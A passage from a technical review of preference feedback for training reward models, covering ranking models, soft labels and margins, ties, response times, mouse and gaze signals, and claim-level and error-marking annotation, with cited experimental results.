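$$C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ depends on the range of the scores and, for the full-ranking method, on the number of responses in each ranking. Halving this bound takes four times as many rankings. The count $n$ refers to rankings, not implied pairs, so splitting 1,000 rankings into 6,000 pairs does not increase it.

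Splitting a ranking into pairs works because, under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken by itself follows the Bradley-Terry model. But splitting treats the pairs as independent and so counts some evidence more than once, which makes it less precise than fitting the full ranking when there are many rankings of more than two responses. Zhu and colleagues' approach to calculating the variance implies that, if the responses are equally good, splitting needs about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match the precision of fitting the full ranking. In their simulations, which used three features and 10 to 500 rankings, fitting the full ranking also gave a smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

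This advantage depends on people ranking responses the way the model assumes. If annotators order the best responses carefully and the rest almost at random, the formula still counts the random part as equally good evidence. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at once, and some of InstructGPT's rankings included more than that.

A small average error in the weights also does not guarantee that the reward model will choose good responses. Zhu and colleagues measured the error only on the kinds of differences that appear in the data. They constructed an example with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the data contain. The estimate for a rarely compared response can be far too high, making it look like the best one. Using a cautious lower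 estimate of each reward avoids this problem, and the loss in expected reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Ranked-choice preference optimization

DPO can also use rankings. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) introduces ranked-choice preference optimization, which replaces the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with a model of choices from larger sets. It accepts a preference pair, the best response in a set, or the top few responses in order.

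The two choice models tested were Plackett-Luce and Mallows-RMJ. Mallows-RMJ uses only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between their scores. Each step down the true order multiplies a response's chance of being the annotator's choice by a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1. With four responses and $\phi = 0.5$, the chances are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. Training with this model makes the largest updates when responses have similar scores and very small ones when the label strongly contradicts the scores. That could limit the damage from a wrong label on an easy pair.

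Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, rather than human annotators to rank them. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini judged Llama's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4-Turbo's. The last two columns give the share of comparisons Llama won, without and with a correction for length.

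| Feedback from each set of five | Training method | Hours of training | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst, as one pair | DPO | 1.5 | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Best and worst, as one pair | Mallows-RMJ | 1.5 | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Best | Plackett-Luce | 3.5 | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Best | Mallows-RMJ | 3.5 | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Top two in order | Plackett-Luce | 3.5 | 47.7% | 40.1% |
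| Top two in order | Mallows-RMJ | 3.5 | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| Top two, split into all implied pairs | DPO | 11.5 | 38.5% | 33.0% |

Tang and Feng emphasize a 19.5-point gain in win rate over IPO, another method that trains on pairs. They chose IPO because they count DPO and several of its variants as special cases of their framework. The gain over DPO is 12.8 points, and about two-thirds of it comes from switching to Mallows-RMJ on the same pairs. The richer feedback adds the other 4.3 points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference.

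After the correction for length, the best ranked method leads DPO by only 0.7 points, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. SimPO, which trains on pairs, had the highest corrected win rate, at 44.2%. Results also varied by language model. The best ranked method's corrected win rate was lower than DPO's on Gemma-2-9B (55.6% compared with 58.0%) but higher on Mistral-7B (29.6% compared with 23.3%).

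Splitting the top-two rankings into pairs gave the worst results in the table and took the longest to train. This is further evidence against treating implied pairs as ordinary data, but the DPO baseline had an advantage because its single pair contained the best and worst of five responses, while many of the split pairs contained responses closer in quality.

Ranking more of the five responses did not clearly help. With Mallows-RMJ, the win rate was 51.2% when training used only the best response, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise.

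The choice of AI judge also affected the result. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, the top-two version of Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by 37.2% to 32.6% when GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, they scored about the same, at 25.8% and 25.9%, and Mallows-RMJ trained on single pairs scored slightly higher, at 27.4%.

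## Strength of preference, ties and response time

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B and 99% prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B a score gap of 0.2, and A and C a gap of 4.6. A project that collects one label for each pair will probably record A as the winner both times, and the two labels count equally in training. The reward model can then learn that the preference for A over C is much stronger only if it also has labels for similar pairs. Knowing the strength of preferences also helps to rank the responses. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out that if annotators strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B must be better than C, even if nobody has compared B with C.

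### Soft labels and required margins

Some projects ask annotators how strong their preference is and use the answer in the loss. They can replace the winner with a soft label $z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "A is slightly better". If $d$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

$$-z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

With $z = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Projects can also keep the winner and subtract a required margin $m$ from the gap, as Meta did for Llama 2:

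$$-\log\sigma(d - m)$$

The table shows the effect of each label when the reward model scores A two points above B. The last column gives the size of the loss's gradient with respect to this gap and the direction in which training moves the gap.

| Label | Loss | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.13 | 0.12, wider |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.13, narrower |
| A is better, required margin of 1 | 0.31 | 0.27, wider |
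| A is better, required margin of 3 | 1.31 | 0.73, wider |

If the reward for A is 2 higher than the reward for B, the model predicts that 88% of annotators prefer A. Training on a soft label of 0.75 narrows this gap, because the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, where the model predicts 75%. A required margin makes training push harder on pairs with strong preferences, but it sets no target gap, so training keeps widening the gap even for pairs labeled "slightly better".

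Required margins also change what the scores mean. If 75% of annotators choose A, the rest choose B, and every label has a required margin of 1, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means 86% of annotators would choose A, rather than 75%. The responses are still in the right order, but the developer has to choose the margin sizes, and no formula converts "significantly better" into a number.

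According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta collected four grades of preference strength for Llama 3 but used them only as a filter. It kept the pairs graded "significantly better" or "better", treated both grades as the same label, and discarded the rest.

### Grades as estimates of average opinion

Liu and colleagues developed a theory of when soft labels work. They define the correct label for a pair as the share of the population that prefers the first response, and assume one condition, that the average grade $Z$ equals this share:

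$$E[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)$$

Individual annotators can be far off as long as their errors cancel. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. For each scale, the table shows one way annotators can meet the condition using only the two grades closest to 0.8.

| Scale | Grades given | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 from 80%, 0 from 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
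| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 from 20%, 0.75 from 80% | 0.8 | 0.01 |

One grade on the five-level scale estimates the share as precisely as 16 plain choices. Tossing a coin that lands on A 75% of the time would turn a grade of 0.75 into a plain choice. The tosses have the same average as the grades, and the loss is linear in the label, so both kinds of label would train the same reward model with unlimited data. With limited data, the toss only adds noise. Liu and colleagues proved that finer grades never increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise, and that the same holds for DPO.

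The theorem does not guarantee any improvement, because annotators who use only the top and bottom of five grades also meet its condition, and their labels have the same variance as plain choices. The variance of 0.01 in the table requires every annotator to know roughly how divided the population is.

To test the theory, the researchers replaced annotators with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They converted its score gaps into probabilities and drew labels on each scale as the table describes, which guaranteed that the condition held. They then trained two smaller reward models on the labels and tested them on RewardBench.

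| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Almost all the practical gain came from adding a middle grade, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of label gave accuracies within about half a point of each other. The 27-billion-parameter model also led the RewardBench rankings at the time, and finer labels convey more of its judgment. Human annotators could not supply labels of that quality, so the gain from their labels would probably be smaller.

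### When annotators use the grades differently

Annotators interpret "slightly better" differently. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B, and half the annotators record this as "slightly better" (0.75) and half as "better" (1). The average label is 0.875, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.9 instead of 1.1.

If the annotators who favor the top grade and those who don't both label a random mix of prompts, the difference between them stretches all the reward gaps similarly and does little harm to the order of responses. The harm is greater if the annotators who favor the top grade mostly label one kind of prompt, such as coding questions. The reward model would then learn larger gaps for code, even with more labels, and during reinforcement learning the language model would drift further from its starting point on code than on other prompts.

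Grades can also break the condition when everyone uses them in the same way. In the Pell Grant example, the 80% of users who slightly dislike the answer that mentions the grant might mark it "slightly worse" (0.25), and the 20% who gain from it might mark it "better" (1). The average is 0.4, although only 20% of users prefer that answer, because the average depends on both how many users are on each side and how strongly they feel. A developer who wants to maximize average satisfaction may prefer this result, but the theory uses a different quantity.

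Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions to say that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the grades a shared numerical meaning, but it also asks annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. If they all predicted accurately, every grade for the Pell Grant answer would be about 0.2, and the data would no longer show the minority's strong preference.

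### Ties as a third outcome

The simplest way to train on a tie is to record it as a soft label of 0.5, as Christiano and colleagues did with "equal" answers. Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict ties. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. For a score gap $d$, their model gives

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

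With $\alpha = 0$ there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With $\alpha = 1.1$, two equally good responses tie half the time:

| Score gap | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 1% |

Davidson (1970) proposed a different formula, which keeps the ratio of A's to B's chances of winning the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. When equal responses tie half the time, it gives the same probabilities as two independent votes that each go to A with probability $\sigma(d/2)$, where a split vote is a tie. In this case, it predicts more ties at large gaps than the previous formula does, with 39% at a gap of 2 and 21% at a gap of 4.

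Training on a tied pair pushes the gap towards zero under all three methods, but the size of the gradient differs. At a gap of 2, it is 0.67 with Rao-Kupper, 0.38 with a soft label of 0.5 and 0.23 with Davidson. Liu and colleagues argue that the tie models are needlessly complicated for reward modeling because their extra parameter needs tuning, they allow only three outcomes, and reinforcement learning does not need the probability of a tie.

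The same researchers tested soft labels of 0.5 by training on 32,768 pairs and replacing a growing share of them with ties. The labels again came from a reward model.

| Share of ties | RewardBench, Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score. Up to 75% ties, the changes in accuracy are mostly about as large as the variation between training runs, so the test is weak evidence that ties raise accuracy, but it does show that a tie can replace a clear pair with almost no loss of accuracy. Ties also made the predicted probabilities far more realistic, since a reward model trained only on clear wins becomes overconfident about close calls. For Gemma, the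 loss measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities fell from 6.5 without ties to 0.6 with 25% ties.

Pairs built to tie can also suppress spurious features, as a later section explains.

### Tied pairs in DPO

Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so developers either discard tied pairs or pick a winner. The widely used binary version of UltraFeedback marks one response as preferred even in some pairs where the AI judge, GPT-4, gave both the same score. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both answers name the same profession, ballet, and score 8.5.

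In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the harm using ties that were identified automatically, not declared by human annotators. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a language model with 7 billion parameters and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. For summarization, they started from human-labeled pairs and, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest margin under a DPO-trained model as the tie.

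Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered quality at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. The trained models also drifted less, as DPO's mathematics predicts. If two responses are equally likely to win, the ideal gap between their implied scores is zero, so the language model should keep the relative probabilities it started with. In the translation data, half the pairs pulled the model back toward its starting point in this way.

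Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson formula and labeled tied pairs as ties. The table compares the results at the weakest drift penalty tested, on held-out translation pairs that a Rao-Kupper rule sorted into clear and tied.

| Training | Average margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation of margin, tied pairs | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified |
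|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87% | 33% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72% | 62% |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75% | 72% |

After training on clear pairs alone, DPO was almost certain about most tied pairs, in one direction or the other. The Rao-Kupper version kept their margins near zero. Both tie-aware versions, which also trained on ties, matched the best quality of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and drifted less. In the published version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

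Part of the benefit of modeling ties may come from the margin it adds to the loss on clear pairs. For a clear pair, the Rao-Kupper loss is $-\log\sigma(d - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the required margin. Guo and colleagues used the same formula with $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives equally good responses about a 24% chance of a tie. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which up to 30% were ties, defined by equal GPT-4 scores, and report higher accuracy than DPO. Their method also beat DPO on data without ties, where the required margin is the only difference.

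### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, which represents a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and moves randomly up and down while drifting towards the better option at a rate $v$. The person chooses A when the total reaches $b$ and B when it reaches $-b$. A larger $b$ describes a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence.

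The model predicts both the choice and the average decision time:

$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The choices therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2bv$. The table gives the average times for $b = 1$.

| Chance of choosing A | Drift $v$ | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
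| 99% | 2.30 | 0.43 |

A near-certain preference takes less than half as long as a close one, so response time can distinguish the two pairs at the start of this section. But a single response time is very noisy. For an even choice, individual times average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is larger than any difference in the table.

The times also cover only the decision. Annotators comparing two long responses may read for several minutes before they decide, and their reading time depends on the length and difficulty of the responses and on how fast they read. A reward model trained on raw times could overestimate the strength of preference between short responses.

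### Comparing times within similar groups

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, reduces this problem by using only the order of the response times, and only within groups where the times are comparable, such as all the comparisons by one annotator. The method sorts each group from the fastest choice to the slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps.

It does this with the Plackett-Luce formula from the section on rankings, applied to gaps between responses instead of to single responses. A fixed gap of 0 comes last in every ranking, which pushes the gap between each chosen response and its rejected one above zero. Suppose an annotator made one fast and one slow choice, and the reward model gives them gaps of 2 and 0.5. The probability of the correct order is

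$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 1} = 0.74 \times 0.62 = 0.46$$

The loss is 0.78. If the gaps were swapped, so that the slow choice had a gap of 2 and the fast choice had a gap of 0.5, the loss would be 1.93. The Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases. For a group with only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix in pairs without a recorded response time.

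Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices and response times for annotators who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry results with 61–83% of the data. A method that converted each time directly into a score gap did worse than Bradley-Terry because it did not account for the differences in speed.

Reward models trained with real human response times performed poorly. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' preferences between language model responses, and grouped the comparisons by annotator and length. The crowdworkers had also rated the strength of each preference, judged several categories and written justifications, so the recorded times covered far more than making the choice. A dataset with a simpler task might give a better result, but nobody has yet shown that response times improve a reward model for text.

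Two other signs of strength in the same dataset did better. Ranking pairs by how far their four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But a project can measure agreement only if it pays for several labels on each pair, and the experiment did not test whether using those labels on new pairs would have improved the model more. Ranking pairs by whether annotators called their preference "clear" or "slight" raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. With only two grades, most rankings contained few differences in strength to compare.

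### Average preferences from anonymous annotators

Researchers could also use response times to estimate average satisfaction, which they cannot do from choices alone when annotators want different things. In the Pell Grant example, the drift-diffusion model predicts that students with 10 points to gain would decide about four times as fast as students with 2 points to gain.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into an estimator. Each annotator $i$ makes one choice $z_i$, recorded as 1 for A and −1 for B, in time $t_i$. The estimated average preference is

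$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

The weight $w_b(t)$ is large for quick choices, where it is roughly $b/t - 1/b$. They prove that it is the only smooth weight for which each person's weighted choice equals their true strength of preference on average. The estimate of the population's average preference is therefore unbiased, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They estimate $b$ mainly from the quickest responses, because very fast choices become rarer as $b$ grows.

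In simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry estimate stopped falling as the data grew, while the new estimator's error kept falling. The test with real human response times used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, a task with almost nothing to read. The target was the average of the participants' preferences. With 5,000 choices, the new estimator scored about 0.998 on a scale where 1 means an estimate points in exactly the right direction, a small improvement over 0.993–0.994 for Bradley-Terry.

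The method assumes that all annotators are equally cautious. If some decide faster, it treats them as having stronger preferences and gives them more influence. A careless annotator who clicks at once would get a very large weight. ResponseRank avoids much of this problem by comparing response times only within the same annotator, but it requires a record of who gave each label. Echenique and colleagues urge developers to record response times, which standard preference datasets for language models, except MultiPref, do not include.

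### Mouse movements and gaze

Developers can also record how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers put questions to two language models side by side and choose the better answer. Every tenth of a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the person was looking. After quality checks, the dataset contained 695 comparisons from 59 workers.

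Readers tended to spend more time on the response they preferred and to finish it. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict readers' choices from features such as reading time and the last character reached.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| All features | 61% |
| 50 selected features, mouse and gaze | 64% |
| Selected features without gaze | 63% |
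| Selected features without mouse | 61% |

The 64% may be too high because the researchers selected the 50 features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data overall, especially for long responses, which people have to scroll through. Gaze mattered more for short responses, where the mouse often stayed still.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight language models, of up to 4 billion parameters, with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions from the features without gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. The workers' own choices raised the score by only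 0.11, but these choices had no confidence scores, so the researchers trained on them with ordinary DPO, which may explain part of the difference.

Human evaluators also preferred the results of training with mouse and gaze data, but they judged one model's answers to only 30 prompts. They did not judge the mouse-only version that had the largest gain.

The predictor takes a person's mouse and gaze data as input, so it cannot score a response that nobody has read. It can label preference pairs for DPO, but people must read each new round of responses, and it cannot replace a reward model during reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse and eye movements without consent.

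## Judging claims, errors and features instead of whole responses

Grades, ties and response times help show how strongly an annotator prefers a response, but not why. Two long responses differ in many ways, and a single label doesn't show which difference decided the choice. Projects can reduce this credit problem by asking annotators about specifics, such as the features that mattered to them, errors in the text or individual claims.

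### What one label leaves open

A fifth explanation of the seasons, response E, is "Because the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer." An annotator compares it with B and chooses B, which is more accurate, longer and better formatted. If a reward model gives each of these three features a weight, and B scores 1 higher than E on each, then the four sets of weights in the table fit the label equally well. The table also shows what each set predicts for A, which is short and correct, against C, which is long and wrong, when neither has headings.

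| What decides the score | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Formatting weight | Chance that B beats E | Chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Length | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Formatting | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Accuracy, with penalties for length and formatting | 4 | −1 | −1 | 88% | 99% |

A preference label comparing A and C would help separate these explanations, but such pairs are rare if the accurate response is nearly always the longer one.

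A feature question can rule out some explanations using only B and E. If the annotator is asked what decided the choice and answers "accuracy", that rules out length alone and formatting alone. Asking which response is more accurate is not enough, because an annotator who chose B for its headings would also answer "B". The annotator could also be asked which response has the better length. Someone who prefers E's length must have chosen B despite its length, and only the last row of the table fits that answer.

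### Asking which features matter

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested questions like these with simulated annotators who compared mushrooms. The mushrooms varied in six features, such as color, shape and smell, and the annotators answered without errors. The researchers trained reward models on four kinds of query:

- a choice between two mushrooms
- the choice, plus a preference between the two on each feature
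- the choice, plus a description of the features that mattered
- the choice, the feature preferences and the description together

The method uses the description to create extra training pairs. It assumes that any feature the annotator leaves out made no difference, so it swaps that feature's values between the two examples and keeps the label. If the annotator chose B over E for accuracy, the method can swap their lengths, their formatting or both, which gives three new pairs. Across all four pairs, the longer response is preferred in two and rejected in two, so the reward model can no longer lower its loss by rewarding length. With six features of which only one matters, a single comparison can produce up to 31 extra pairs.

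The full query needed the fewest comparisons to produce an accurate reward model, and choices alone needed the most. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Peng and colleagues show the reduction as learning curves and do not give an overall figure. They also measure it in comparisons rather than answers, and a single comparison that asks for a choice and a preference on each of six features takes seven answers.

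A similar advantage appeared in a flight-booking task that used descriptions written by real people. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features.

In a further study, 36 people judged mushrooms using scoring rules that the researchers gave them. Twelve made choices only, twelve also compared every feature, and twelve did both and described what mattered. The full query again trained the best reward models. People who compared every feature took significantly longer than those who only chose, and found the task more frustrating. Those who also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, although they had the most to do. With twelve people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in time.

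### Marking errors in the text

Responses to most prompts don't come with a short list of features, but annotators can mark their errors. In an early example, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), human annotators read a question, some Wikipedia passages and an answer from T5-Large, then marked three categories of error. Two annotators labeled 300 of the answers.

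| Error category | Unit of text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% |

Wu and colleagues report that agreement was higher than for choices between two responses, and attribute this to the more concrete definitions, but they give no agreement figure for those choices. The percentages in the table include agreement by chance. Annotators marked 75% of responses as incomplete, and two people who each marked 75% at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers used whole sentences and parts of sentences as units.

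Annotators spent about six minutes on each question, whether they marked the errors in one response and wrote a corrected version or compared all six pairs from four responses. From about 2,800 questions, the researchers obtained 14,981 preference pairs without ties using comparisons, or 15,438 labeled parts of sentences and 5,011 labeled sentences using error marking. The preference data covered four times as many responses.

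The researchers trained a separate reward model for each error category. During reinforcement learning, the total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, before the usual penalty for drift, was

$$\sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(x, y, j)$$

where $R_k$ is the reward model for category $k$, $w_k$ its weight and $j$ a unit of text. The models for irrelevant text and factual errors gave each unit +1 or −1 as soon as the language model finished it. In response C, the false sentence about the Earth's distance from the Sun would lose a point without affecting the score of a true sentence beside it.

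To test the benefit of scoring each sentence separately, the researchers also trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using the same toxicity classifier to score either the whole output or the change in toxicity after each sentence. They sampled four outputs for each prompt, took the highest toxicity score of the four, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with whole-output scores and 0.081 with sentence scores. Sentence scores also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, although this saves computing, not annotator time.

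For question answering, human evaluators compared the new method with ordinary RLHF on 200 questions. They judged the new method's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They judged its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The reward model for completeness ordered 70.9% of its test pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences. Wu and colleagues take this as support for asking narrower questions. But they built the completeness training pairs automatically, by checking how much of a corrected answer's information each response contained. Labels made by a fixed rule are probably easier to predict than human choices, so the narrower question may not explain the whole gap.

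*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* had annotators both mark spans and choose between two responses, so it doesn't show whether people would read as carefully if they marked a single response on its own.

### Comparing claim by claim

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the choice between two responses but changes how annotators read them. GPT-4 splits each response into claims that each contain one piece of information. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter gray. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword for what they share. Annotators can still read the original text.

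The researchers recruited 160 people online and took ten pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Each person judged five pairs with this interface and five with the plain text. Their choices matched the dataset's existing human labels 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them. The claims added an average of 18 seconds per comparison. They helped most when people were unsure, with a gain of 6.4 percentage points among the 138 participants who reported less than full certainty. Some participants preferred the plain text for simple questions.

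If the existing labels are correct and the errors are random, a gain of 4.7 points halves the number of labels needed, according to the flip-rate formula in the section on label noise. The interface would then save annotator time whenever a plain comparison takes longer than about 18 seconds, which is likely when each response has at least five sentences. But the gain is uncertain, because the study used only ten pairs and the difference was moderately significant (p = 0.03).

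Shi and colleagues also tested the links and the gray shading with 36 other people. Accuracy was 66.7% with both, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. Each figure comes from about 108 judgments and has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the differences are too small to show which part of the interface helps.

### Adding reasons to a choice

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) measured efficiency in feedback time instead of the number of labels. The experiments used control tasks, not language models. A person first judged whether each of two short clips of a simulated racing car was safe. If only one was safe, it won with a label of 1. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, which received a soft label of 0.75. Two unsafe clips counted as a tie.

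| Question | Seconds per pair | Minutes for 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 7.09 | 59 |
| Choice, with ties allowed | 7.36 | 62 |
| Choice with safety reasons | 7.88 | 66 |

Giving safety reasons took one annotator 11% longer than making a plain choice, and a second annotator 27% longer (8.09 seconds instead of 6.39). The car trained with these reasons left the road significantly less often but covered less of the track.

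Collecting reasons also reduced the harm from errors on the less important pairs, in which both cars stayed on the road. When the researchers gave wrong answers to 60% of these pairs, the method with reasons lost less performance than plain choices did. A wrong answer on such a pair changes the label from 0.75 to 0.25, instead of from 1 to 0. Errors on pairs with unsafe driving were much more harmful, and the method failed when more than 15% of those answers were wrong. The two annotators disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with unsafe driving and 23% of the others, not counting pairs that either of them skipped.

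Smaller units were sometimes less efficient. Labeling a single moment of driving as good, neutral or unsafe took only 1.66 seconds, but 20 minutes of comparing whole clips produced a much better driver than 20 minutes of labeling moments.

### Where decomposition can go wrong

Before annotators can judge parts of a response, someone has to decide which parts they will judge. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each task may need its own error categories and that defining them takes considerable work. If annotators rate only accuracy and length, their ratings won't show that a response was condescending. A choice between whole responses can reflect this, even if it doesn't explain it. Automatic methods for finding features in finished datasets, covered in a later section, can help developers notice what they left out.

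Annotators may also name only the most important feature, and the swapping method will then treat the others as irrelevant. The swaps are hard to make in text, because changing one property of a response often changes others. For example, adding B's headings to a one-line answer would make it longer than one line.

Judgments of separate parts may not capture the value of the whole, even when the parts are well chosen. Peng and colleagues assume that a reward is the sum of separate feature rewards, but note that this fails for someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about its size, color or bounciness. Similarly, a response can consist of true claims in an order that makes no sense. Shi and colleagues advise against using their interface to judge coherence, tone or style.

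Adding up claim scores can also favor longer responses, because they contain more claims. Shi and colleagues added up scores this way in a simulation with an AI judge. They had removed pairs of responses whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so neither the simulation nor the human study shows how splitting responses into claims affects length bias.

When annotators judge parts of a response, developers have to decide how much each part counts. In the question-answering experiment, doubling the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened responses by about a third and made them less complete and less factual. Without the relevance model, responses became about three-quarters longer as the language model copied from the passages. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a similar problem in a racing task with obstacles. Giving collisions less weight also made the car hit more potholes, because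 other cars pushed it into them. A choice between whole responses reflects the annotator's view of these trade-offs, so developers could use such choices to estimate the weights.

Finally, annotators may miss what the interface doesn't emphasize. One participant in the *DxHF* study warned that people might analyze the claims without reading the text as a whole. If the relevance model fades an important claim, every annotator sees it faded and may make the same mistake. A project can test for this by asking other annotators to judge a sample of the pairs from the original text alone.

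## Using differences in a model's activations

Annotators still judge only text, but developers can compare a language model's activations on the preferred and rejected responses instead of training a reward model or running DPO on the preference pairs.

### From preference pairs to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token.

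To get an activation contrast, a developer runs the model on a prompt followed by the preferred response and records the activations $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token or averaged over the response. The developer does the same with the rejected response, subtracts the second list from the first, and averages the differences over all $n$ pairs:

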